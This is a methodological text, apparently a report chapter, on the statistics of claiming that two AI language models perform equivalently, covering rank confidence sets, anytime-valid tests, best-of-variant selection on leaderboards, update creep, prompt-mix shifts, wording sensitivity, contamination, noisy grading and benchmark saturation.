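If 3 of a model's 19 rivals are significantly better and 9 are significantly worse, the confidence set for its rank runs from 4 to 11. This set covers one model, chosen in advance. To cover every model's rank at once, the evaluator has to correct for all 380 ordered pairs. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) formalizes this distinction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such sets to certify that a model is in the top k, which requires its worst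 possible rank to be k or better. The models whose best possible rank is 1 form a confidence set for the best model.

Like Arena's rank spreads, these sets have no margin, so sharing a rank is not evidence of parity. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, followed the 20 highest-scoring of 395 models through six benchmarks and grouped them into tiers. A model drops to a lower tier only when the data show that a model in the tier above is better. Halfway through the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the models formed 1.1 tiers on average, so nearly all 20 shared the top one. By the end, the method had established 82% of the differences among them on the full benchmark, so they had shared a tier only because there were too few results to separate them.

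To show that one of 20 models is close to the best, an evaluator can run a non-inferiority test against each of the other 19. If the model passes all 19 tests at a 2-point margin, the evaluator can claim that it is within 2 points of the best model, whichever that is. This single claim needs no correction for multiple testing. An evaluator who checks all 20 models this way and announces each one that qualifies must correct for 20 claims, far fewer than the 190 pairwise comparisons among them.

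### Checking results more than once

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the evaluator computes it once, at a sample size that does not depend on the results. An evaluator who checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result gets more false positives. With two equal models, five evenly spaced looks raise the false positive rate of a difference test at the 5% level to about 14%, and ten looks to about 19%. Equivalence tests have the same problem. If the true gap equals the equivalence margin, five looks can raise the chance of a false parity claim from 5% to about 13%.

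Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and recomputed their rank sets at 200 evenly spaced looks. Standard rank sets with Holm's correction were wrong at one or more looks in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. When the sets were computed only once, at a planned point, they were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

An evaluator who knows the number of looks in advance can use a stricter threshold at each. With five planned looks, running each one-sided test at about 1.7% keeps the overall error rate at 5%. A leaderboard with no fixed schedule needs an anytime-valid method, which controls the error rate however often the evaluator looks and whenever they stop.

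Khosravi and Huo's method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and, on each question, stakes a fixed fraction of the current total, say 12%, on model A outscoring model B. The money grows by 12% when only A is right, shrinks by 12% when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach 20 units, the evaluator can conclude that A is better, with an error rate of at most 5% across all looks. The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so the method averages the money of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In simulations with 200 looks, it was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

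In the 1,000-question example, where only A is right on 60 questions and only B is right on 50, the gamblers end with an average of 0.93 units, which is no evidence that A is better.

An evaluator can adapt the bet to a margin. To rule out that A is 2 points or more worse than B, the payouts must make the bet exactly fair when A is 2 points worse. The gambler loses the stake when only B is right, wins 104% of it when only A is right, and wins 2% of it on every other question. In the example, the average is 16.2 units after 1,000 questions, short of the required 20. A easily passed the ordinary non-inferiority test on the same data, with a p-value of 0.002, so allowing looks at any time substantially reduces the test's power. A parity claim also requires a second bet to reach 20 units, to rule out that A is better by 2 points or more.

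The gaps that such bets have not ruled out form an anytime-valid confidence interval, or confidence sequence. With the stated probability, this interval contains the true gap at every look simultaneously. An evaluator can therefore apply the usual interval rule and claim parity as soon as the interval lies inside the margin.

Kotawala estimated that an anytime-valid test on MMLU-Pro needs 2.15 times as many questions as an ordinary difference test. It left five of the nine neighbouring pairs of models unresolved, instead of four. The extra pair was the fifth and sixth models, which are 1.88 points apart. That difference is highly significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.00006) but does not meet the stricter standard. The ordinary test is right for someone who tests a finished benchmark once, while the stricter standard suits a leaderboard whose operators can keep adding questions and stop when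 they like.

Anytime-valid methods can also reduce computation, because an evaluator can stop testing a model as soon as the question about it is answered. Khosravi and Huo used 6.2% of the computation of a full evaluation to determine whether each of 395 models was in the top three on MMLU. Their method requires a set of models fixed in advance, with every model answering the same questions until the evaluator drops it. It does not cover human votes, for which other anytime-valid methods exist, or leaderboards that keep adding models. Arena added models to at least one of its leaderboards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

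### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can test several variants of a model and publish only the best result. If ten variants are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 Elo points, that is about 15 points. The published confidence interval does not account for this bias, because its formula assumes that nobody chose the model for its score. If all ten variants are worse than a rival by exactly the equivalence margin, the chance that at least one passes the test is about 40%.

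*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena. (This is a different Singh from the one who studied compressed models.) It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on the leaderboard for image-reading models. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

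They also simulated the benefit of choosing the best variant. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. These figures are inconsistent, and both depend on how much the simulated scores vary. If the variants were equally good, gaining 100 points by testing 10 of them would require a standard error of about 65 points, far more than Arena's scores have.

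They then ran two experiments on the real site, using models from Cohere, where several of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference (p is about 0.26). A developer could therefore gain places by submitting identical copies and keeping the higher-scoring one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

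In its reply, Arena disputed the size of the effect. It said the simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and it estimated the gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that the bias from luck disappears as new votes arrive.

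Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible. The highest score among 50 equal variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, and with 3,000 decisive votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the bias is about 14 points. Singh and colleagues therefore seem to have overstated the benefit of luck alone. But even an 11-point bias is larger than a 10-point margin, so it could determine whether two leading models are declared equivalent.

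If the final score also includes the votes from private testing, Arena's argument about new votes is correct only in the long run. With 3,000 of those votes and 2,000 from after the release, 60% of the bias remains. An evaluator can remove the bias completely by choosing the variant with one set of votes and testing parity with another.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private result and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena instead proposed marking a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader "preliminary" tag, which applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release and stays until the model has enough new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers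 to test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. A developer that puts a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Readers can see from the tag that a score may shift, but they would need to know the number of private variants to judge how far luck might have raised it.

### Why parity claims do not chain

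If A is equivalent to B within 2 points and B is equivalent to C within 2 points, A and C could still be almost 4 points apart. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and each of five updates lowers its accuracy by 1.5 points. Every update is within 2 points of the previous version, so it will pass a large enough equivalence test. After five updates, accuracy is 72.5%, a loss of 7.5 points.

Passing all five tests reliably takes a lot of data. At an 11% discordance rate, an update that loses 1.5 points needs about 70,000 questions to have a 99% chance of passing. With 2,360 questions, the chance is about 18%. But a developer who submits ten similar updates, with independent errors in each test, has about an 86% chance that at least one passes.

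Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". *A victim of its own progress*, a review of trials in migraine prevention, describes how it can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the one before. The review recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo.

The problem is more pressing for software because developers can update it often and cheaply. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules for automatically approving updates to a diagnostic program. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

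In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so eight updates would lower both by 5 points, the full margin. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures declined steadily and ended well below their starting values.

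The simplest remedy is to test every version against a fixed reference, such as the original model. With a 2-point margin, the second of the five updates in the earlier example would almost certainly fail, because it is already 3 points below the original. To get the same guarantee by testing successive versions against each other, a developer would have to split the 2 points among the five updates, leaving a margin of 0.4 points for each test. Each test would then need 25 times as many questions, about 59,000 instead of 2,360.

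A fixed reference protects the original level of performance, but not later improvements. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between declining for ten rounds and improving for ten. Comparing each update with the original did worst of all the rules, about as badly as approving every update. Once the program was much better than the original, even a large decline left it good enough to pass. Comparing with the latest version worked best here, although it had failed in the first simulation.

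Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. This prevents both slow decline from the original and the loss of later gains. The developer does not need to correct for testing one update against several earlier versions, but has to correct for testing many updates, since each is another chance for a bad approval. One of their rules limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds to 0.2 by making each test stricter. In the simulations, it controlled the decline without blocking many good updates. They tested each update only on data collected after it was proposed, so a developer could not tune it to the test.

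The same approach would work for language models if earlier versions remain available. For a fixed benchmark, a developer can save each version's answers and compare them with a new version's answers question by question. If the comparison uses human votes, the old model has to stay on the site to receive new ones. The error guarantees also assume that the data come from the same distribution throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees can fail when the population changes, for example when patients change or users start asking for different things.

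## When the prompts change

An equivalence test supports parity on one prompt distribution, or mix of requests. Two models can stop being equivalent without either changing if users start asking for different things. A buyer's requests may also have been unlike those in the evaluation from the start.

### The gap by prompt type

Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into types. Type g makes up a share w_g of all prompts, and Δ_g is A's score minus B's on that type. The overall gap is a weighted sum, as it is for a suite of benchmarks:

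Δ = Σ w_g Δ_g.

Suppose B leads A by 3 points on routine prompts, which are 70% of the mix, and trails by 7 points on hard prompts, which are the other 30%. The overall gap (A minus B) is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 7 = 0, so the models are level. If hard prompts rise to half of the mix, the gap becomes 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 7 = 2, so B trails by 2 points.

For any share h of hard prompts, the gap is −3 + 10h points. With a margin of 2 points, the models are equivalent only when h is between 10% and 50%. Testing more prompts from the original mix would not reveal this limit, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

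### Naming a target and reweighting to it

The easiest remedy is to state the mix of prompts in the claim, as in "equivalent within 2 points on the requests our customers sent in October". Readers can then judge whether their own requests are similar. But the evaluator has to collect and classify real prompts, which may be private, and the description goes out of date as customers change.

A target can be described by profession. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, sorted the users of its chat application into 12 professions by their most recent job titles. It analysed 583,043 opening prompts from ordinary chats and 108,176 from side-by-side comparisons of models, and found that people in different professions use language models for different things. A parity claim based on programmers' prompts may therefore be of little use to a hospital.

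An evaluator who has results for each type can also reweight them to a new target. If the target gives type g a share v_g, the reweighted gap is Σ v_g d_g, where d_g is the observed gap on that type, and its standard error follows from

SE² = Σ v_g² σ_g² / n_g.

Here n_g is the number of prompts of type g in the sample, and σ_g² is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one such prompt. Reweighting widens the interval when the target gives a lot of weight to a type that is scarce in the sample. The table uses 5,000 prompts (3,500 routine and 1,500 hard) and assumes that the models disagree on 11% of each type.

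| Hard prompts in the target | Gap, in points | 90% interval | Prompts from the target that would be as precise | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (as sampled) | 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 4,770 | Yes |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 4,200 | Not shown |
| 90% | 6 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 1,840 | No |

Reweighting loses little precision here until the target is nearly all hard prompts. It loses much more when a prompt type is rare in the sample. If hard prompts were only 5.5% of the sample but half of the target, the interval would be 2.2 times as wide as the unweighted one.

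Reweighting assumes that prompts of each type are alike in the sample and the target. If the hard prompts in the sample are mostly mathematics and the buyer's are mostly contract law, the reweighted gap will be wrong, and its confidence interval will not reflect the error. An evaluator also cannot reweight towards a type the sample does not contain.

### Parity on every type, or on nearby mixes

An evaluator can instead run an equivalence test on each type. If the gap is inside the margin on every type, it is inside the margin for every mix of those types, because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. This gives the strongest guarantee but requires the most prompts. With two types, a 2-point margin and 11% disagreement, an 80% chance of passing both tests takes about 2,930 prompts of each type, even if the models are equal. An evaluator who draws prompts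 at random would need about 9,800 in total if 30% of them are hard, and about 53,000 if 5.5% are. Deliberately collecting more hard prompts reduces the total.

A less demanding claim is that the gap stays inside the margin for every mix within a stated distance of the original. A convenient distance ρ is the share of prompts that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other, which is half the sum of |v_g − w_g|. Moving from 70–30 to 50–50 is a distance of 0.2. The gap under the new mix is

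Δ(v) = Δ(w) + Σ (v_g − w_g) Δ_g.

To raise the gap as much as possible, a shift has to remove prompts of the type with the smallest gap, Δ_min, and replace them with prompts of the type with the largest, Δ_max. Replacing a share ρ of the prompts in this way adds ρ(Δ_max − Δ_min). The opposite replacement lowers the gap by the same amount. The gap therefore stays inside the margin m for every mix within distance ρ if

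|Δ(w)| + ρ(Δ_max − Δ_min) < m.

In the example, the original gap is 0 and the gaps by type differ by 10 points, so the claim holds for any distance below 2/10, or 0.2. The 50–50 mix is at a distance of exactly 0.2, so its gap reaches the full 2 points.

An evaluator has only estimates of these true gaps, so the solution is to apply the interval rule to the most extreme mixes. At a distance of 0.1 in the example, those mixes have 20% and 40% hard prompts, and with 5,000 prompts both intervals lie inside the margin. The largest distance that passes is about 0.12, compared with 0.2 if the evaluator knew the gaps exactly.

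The bound can be too strict or too lenient. Splitting prompts into many small types makes it too strict, because chance inflates the largest gap and deflates the smallest. With 20 types of 250 prompts each, two models that are equal on every type would typically show a largest and smallest gap about 8 points apart. An evaluator who put those gaps into the formula would conclude that parity within 2 points holds only up to a distance of about 0.25, when it really holds for every mix of those types.

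The bound covers only the prompt types that the evaluator measured, so it is too lenient when new types appear. If 2% of requests are of a new type on which A is always right and B is always wrong, those requests add 2 percentage points to the gap. A buyer can reduce this risk by checking how often recent requests fit none of the existing types.

### How the mix on Arena has changed

Arena's scores depend on what its visitors ask, and its design choices change the mix of prompts. According to its changelog, Arena began in March 2026 to convert 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. It has counted votes from these battles on its leaderboards since 12 May. The battles begin partway through a conversation and skew towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and following instructions.

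In the new votes, voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry model it fits for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The software estimates the size of each advantage and keeps it out of the models' scores.

Those corrections do not undo the change in the prompts, and they aren't meant to. Each model's score is now an average over a harder mix of prompts, so two models that were level in April may separate by June. Arena also discards battles within direct chats when the visitor skips the vote, so every remaining vote in those battles picks a winner. Counting ties as half-wins brings two scores closer together, so a smaller share of ties would by itself widen the gap.

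Models that left the site before March 2026 received all their votes on the older mix of prompts. An evaluator cannot fix this by matching prompts, because different pairs of models almost never receive the same Arena prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes. Votes from direct battles between the two models avoid the problem. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare scores within a category, using Arena's published history of category leaderboards.

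Arena's Expert category shows how much the type of prompt can matter. Arena introduced it in November 2025 for very specific prompts that require deep reasoning. These make up 5.5% of prompts, compared with about a third for the older Hard category, and Arena says the Expert category separates models more sharply.

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on general and Expert prompts for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. Two models with nearly equal scores on general prompts had very different scores on Expert prompts.

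| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Opus 4.5's lead | Opus 4.5's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | −5 | 49.3% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | +105 | 64.7% |

If the general scores cover all prompts, Grok 4.1 must have led by about 11 points on the 94.5% that are not Expert. If a quarter of a company's requests were Expert-level, Opus 4.5 would then lead by about 17 points, which is outside a 10-point margin, and if half were, it would lead by about 45 points.

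The 105-point gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. Opus 4.5 gained more on Expert prompts than any of the other 138 models, and the most extreme of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. The intervals for Expert scores should also be about four times as wide as those for overall scores, because they are based on about 5.5% of the votes. But a gap this large is unlikely to be mostly noise. Across models, the median "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 15 points higher on Expert prompts than on general ones, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower.

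Restricting the prompts does not always separate models. In Arena's (2026) scores for 22 November, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Neon tied at 1512 overall. On software and IT prompts, which account for about a third of the votes, they scored 1545 and 1541. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points overall but by only 1 on software and IT prompts. A buyer who wants a coding assistant could therefore find Carbon and Argon closer than their overall scores imply.

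### When users change

Prompts also change when no leaderboard operator intervenes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies such changes with a method called LENS. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access.

They split the English requests by date, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by region. This gave 27 training sets and 192 pairings of a training set with test prompts from a later period, another group or another region. They trained three small open-weight models on each set, which produced 81 models. For each pairing and base model, they compared the model trained on that set with one trained from the same base on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o chose the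 better answer on 100 prompts per comparison, or 57,600 in total.

The similarity score in the table compares the training and test prompts. It is close to 1 when they are alike, and it averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same data.

| Test prompts come from | Pairings | Similarity to training prompts | Matched copy won | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
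| Another user group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average performance loss of 73%. That figure is the share of comparisons the mismatched model lost, so it measures how consistently the matched copy was better, and accuracy could have fallen by far less than 73%.

The amount of shift does not explain the pattern either. Prompts from another user group were slightly more similar to the training prompts than those from a later period, yet mismatched models lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons. One reason may be that the matched copies in the time comparisons also trained on data from the earlier months, so the two models had seen much of the same material. Another may be that heavy users sent many requests built from the same template, so a matched copy could have trained on near-duplicates of test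 prompts even though the training and test sets shared no prompts.

For parity claims, the study is most relevant to specialised products. If two companies tune the same base model on their own customers' requests, their products could tie on a mix of both sets of requests while each wins easily on its own company's set. The study is much less relevant to the leading general models, because it compared small models trained on different prompts, not rival products. Its results over time are also milder, with the matched copy winning about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, just inside a margin of 45% to 55%.

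### When only the wording changes

A model may also receive the same question with typos, different wording or stray line breaks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made such changes to eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. They misspelled or split words, padded prompts with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, added personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to reach the original answer.

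They then ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure counts any reordering, even a swap between two nearly equal models, and each model answered only once per condition, so some swaps would have happened without a change in wording.

Rank correlations measure how much the models' order changed. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same, and with six models it falls to 0.94 when two neighbours swap. Padding prompts with line breaks gave an average of 0.63, so the order changed considerably. Adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.91, only slightly more change than one swap.

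Whether two models appear equivalent can depend on how the prompts are written, as with Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion parameters. On the original multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 led by 1.7 points. Its lead was 1.3 points with typos and 10.2 points with line breaks around the prompt. When GPT-4o changed the sentence structure, Llama 3.3 trailed by 1.5 points. Across the 15 kinds of change that Romanou and colleagues tested, the observed gap was within 2 points for nine and larger for six.

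An evaluator can treat wording as one more thing to sample. Over those 15 changes, Llama 3.3's average lead was 2.2 points. If the changes were a random sample of the ways people and software format a question, the 90% interval for the average lead would run from about 0.7 to 3.7 points, so the results would not support parity within 2 points. But the changes were chosen to find weaknesses, so they are not a random sample. Five line breaks before and after a question may be rare in typed messages but common in text that a program assembles, so the evaluator has to decide whether the claim covers one or both.

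The commercial models were sensitive to wording too. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5 by 4.7 points on the original multiple-choice questions, by 2.7 with extra spaces in the text, and by about 10 after one kind of paraphrase. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably understates its ability. In a separate check, letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced the average loss from changed wording from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

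A developer who picks the wording can exploit this sensitivity. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 different instructions on each of 11 datasets. Most models' published scores were above the median for those instructions. When one model used its best instructions and its rivals kept their defaults, some rankings changed, with one model rising from fifth place to third. When one model used its best instructions and its rivals used their worst, any of the six could come first. That is possible only if one party controls every model's instructions, as a company does when it publishes its own comparison table.

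Evaluators can prevent this by giving all the models the same set of wordings, chosen in advance, and averaging the results. A related problem is that an ordinary test may find that a model responds differently to two questions with the same meaning. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) address this with a null hypothesis that covers a whole set of equivalent wordings, so a difference counts only if it exceeds what irrelevant rewording produces. Their test compares one model's responses to different questions, but the idea would also suit a claim that two models give interchangeable outputs.

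### When a model has seen the questions

A weaker model can look level with a stronger one if it trained on the benchmark's questions and remembers the answers.

Suppose A would score 80% on new questions and B 70%. If B has memorised a third of the benchmark, it gets all of those questions right and 70% of the rest, for a total of 80%. In general, if a and b are the two models' true accuracies and B answers every memorised question correctly, it ties with A when it has memorised a share

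c = (a − b) / (1 − b).

Memorising a small share of the questions can hide a small gap in accuracy. If B's true accuracy is 78%, it needs to have memorised only about 9% of the questions to match A's 80%.

Contamination is one way the gap between two models can depend on the type of prompt. In the first example, A leads by 10 points on unseen questions, which are two-thirds of the benchmark, and trails by 20 on the rest, so the average gap is zero. Nearly all of a buyer's own requests are unseen, so the gap that matters to the buyer is 10 points. Adding questions from the same contaminated source would make the evaluator more confident in the false tie.

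Evaluators can avoid contamination by using questions that neither model can have seen, either because the questions were written after both models finished training or because the evaluator has never published them. To test only for parity, an evaluator can run the equivalence test on these questions alone, which takes about 2,360 questions at a 2-point margin and 11% disagreement. Showing that contamination affected the public benchmark takes more questions, because the evaluator must compare the gap between the models on old questions with the gap on new ones, and both gaps are uncertain. Detecting a 2-point difference between the two gaps with 80% power takes about 4,300 questions of each kind.

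A model's score may fall on new questions because they are harder, so the fall alone does not prove contamination. Comparing the gap between models A and B on the public and new questions helps, because harder questions lower both scores. But if A is stronger, its lead may also grow on harder questions, which would look like contamination in B. To check for this, evaluators can also test an older model that finished training before the public questions appeared. If A's lead over the older model is the same on both sets, harder questions are a less likely explanation for B's decline.

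Paraphrasing the public questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it can help detect memorisation because a model that has memorised a question's exact wording should do worse on a reworded version. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 lost 4.5 to 5.7 points on paraphrased questions, while Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4. GPT-5 may have memorised more of the originals, or it may only be more sensitive to wording. Paraphrasing also would not reveal that a model had memorised the underlying fact or solution.

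Private questions also lose value with use. When an evaluator tests a commercial model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could train later models on them, unless its terms of service rule that out. An evaluator who tests each new release with the same private set may therefore need to replace some questions every time.

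## Whether the evaluation could have detected a difference

An equivalence test assumes that the evaluation measures the gap at its true size. If the grading is partly random, or the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, the measured gap is smaller than the true one and a false claim of equivalence can pass the test. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one assay sensitivity. For AI models, it means an evaluation's ability to reveal a real difference of the size that matters. Unlike power, it does not improve when the evaluator adds more questions of the same kind.

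A trial that finds one drug better than another was evidently able to detect a difference, but a trial that finds two drugs equivalent may not have been. If half of the patients stop taking their tablets, both groups will do about equally badly, and a useless drug may look as good as the one it replaces. Careless measurement therefore makes it harder for a company to prove that its product is better and easier to prove that it is no worse.

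### How random grading hides a gap

Suppose model A would score 80% and model B 75% with perfect grading, but the grading program marks 30% of answers right or wrong by coin flip. A's score becomes 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71% and B's becomes 67.5%, so the true 5-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points. In general, if a share r of the marks is random, a true gap of Δ is measured as (1 − r)Δ.

With a margin of 5 points, an equivalence test should declare these two models equivalent at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often it would do so if the models disagreed on 11% of questions under perfect grading.

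| Questions | False parity claims, perfect grading | False parity claims, 30% random marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 99% |

As with an AI judge that marks some answers wrongly, asking more questions makes a false claim of equivalence more likely. An evaluator trying to show that A is better needs more questions to overcome the random marks. Detecting the 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 340 questions with perfect grading and 1,970 with the random marks.

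An evaluator who knows r can multiply the margin by 1 − r, which gives 3.5 points here. To estimate r, people have to check a random sample of the program's marks, including those on answers it marked right.

Scoring rules can also shrink the measured gap between two models. GSM8K asks for worked solutions, so a program called an extraction filter has to find the final answer in the text and compare it with the key. In a small exploratory study, Singh applied a different filter to the same GSM8K outputs from one model, which changed its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. This change was larger than any effect of compression that he reports, though he tested only one model on one task.

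The higher score is probably more accurate, because a wrong number rarely matches the answer key by accident. If so, the other filter credited only about 41% of the correct answers. Two models that write their answers in the same style would lose credit at the same rate, so a true 5-point gap would shrink to about 2 points. If only one model used the format that the filter accepted, two models that are equally good at mathematics could score 33 points apart. Evaluators can guard against both errors by reading a sample of the rejected answers and publishing the outputs so that others can rescore them.

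### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared get nearly everything right. If two models both score above 98%, their scores differ by less than 2 points, however much their abilities differ on harder tasks. With enough questions, they will therefore pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

The non-profit ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI models. Ten entries in its results table score 98.5% on the oldest benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. They include GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are 6.6 points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and at least 35 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but fell far behind it on harder benchmarks.

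Evaluators can replace a saturated benchmark with harder questions, or they can require a model to answer correctly more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

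The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table compares two of them with the weakest model in the study.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers right | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| A single answer right | 97.8% | 95.6% | 68.7% |
| All 16 answers right | 92.4% | 80.5% | 18.6% |

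If an evaluator counted a question as solved when any of 16 attempts succeeded, Flash-Lite would pass as equivalent to Astra at a margin of 5 points, even though it gets nearly a third of questions wrong on a single attempt.

The choice of measure also changes whether Astra and Carbon count as equivalent. If the errors in their scores are independent, the 90% interval for Astra's lead on a single answer runs from 0.3 to 4.1 points, so the two models are equivalent at a margin of 5. On all 16 answers it runs from 5.4 to 18.4, so the gap is larger than 5. A difference test also separates the models more reliably on the stricter measure, with a p-value of about 0.003 for all 16 answers and 0.06 for single answers.

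A five-point difference means something different on each measure, so the evaluator has to choose the measure that matches the work. A programmer who can see that code has failed and ask again needs a model that succeeds at least once in several attempts, while a company that processes invoices without checking them needs one that succeeds every time.

Kelly and colleagues' scores understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy requests, because they kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong in four tries. Their grading seems accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed those marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might have been right. But Kelly and colleagues report no such check on answers marked right. If the grader had passed a tenth of the wrong answers, every measured gap between models on single answers would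 have shrunk by a tenth.

### Positive controls

An evaluator can test an evaluation's sensitivity by including a positive control, a third model that earlier evidence shows to be weaker than the reference model by about the equivalence margin. If the evaluation can't distinguish the control from the reference, it also couldn't have detected a gap of that size between the two models claimed to be equivalent.

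A significant difference between the control and the reference is not enough to show that the evaluation works. In the grading example, a control that is truly 5 points weaker than A would appear only 3.5 points weaker. With 10,000 questions, that gap would still be more than six standard errors from zero, so an evaluator who relied on significance would wrongly conclude that the evaluation works.

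A stricter check is to run the parity test on the control. A control exactly at the margin should pass at most 5% of the time, so a pass is a strong sign that the evaluation shrinks measured gaps between models. With 30% random marks and 10,000 questions, the control would pass 86% of the time, so the evaluator would usually detect the problem. With 1,000 questions, the control would pass only 21% of the time and the evaluator would usually miss the problem, but any other model 5 points weaker than A would also pass only 21% of the time.

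The main difficulty is knowing how much weaker the control is. Evidence from an earlier benchmark may not carry over to new questions. An evaluator can instead make a control by changing 5% of the reference model's answers from right to wrong, which creates a 5-point gap. This checks the grading but not whether the questions are hard enough to separate real models, because the gap would appear even on a benchmark that every real model had saturated.

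The control also has to be weaker at the specific ability the claim is about. An easy way to make a weaker copy of a model is to reduce its reasoning effort, the setting for how much it thinks before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that doing this to Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its chance of getting all 16 answers right by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on tasks that involve reading images. If an evaluator used this copy as a control on a mixed benchmark, the overall drop of 17.4 points would be almost no evidence that the benchmark could detect a difference in vision.

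Some studies have a positive control without calling it one. In the Microsoft translation study, the hand-corrected Google translations were the control. A control shows only what a study can detect under the conditions tested. The raters scored single sentences, so this control could not show whether the study would detect a difference in whole articles.

### Equal test conditions

A positive control can't reveal a setup that handicaps only one of the two models. The software around a model, its reasoning effort, its budget, its tools and the scoring rule can each create or hide a gap.

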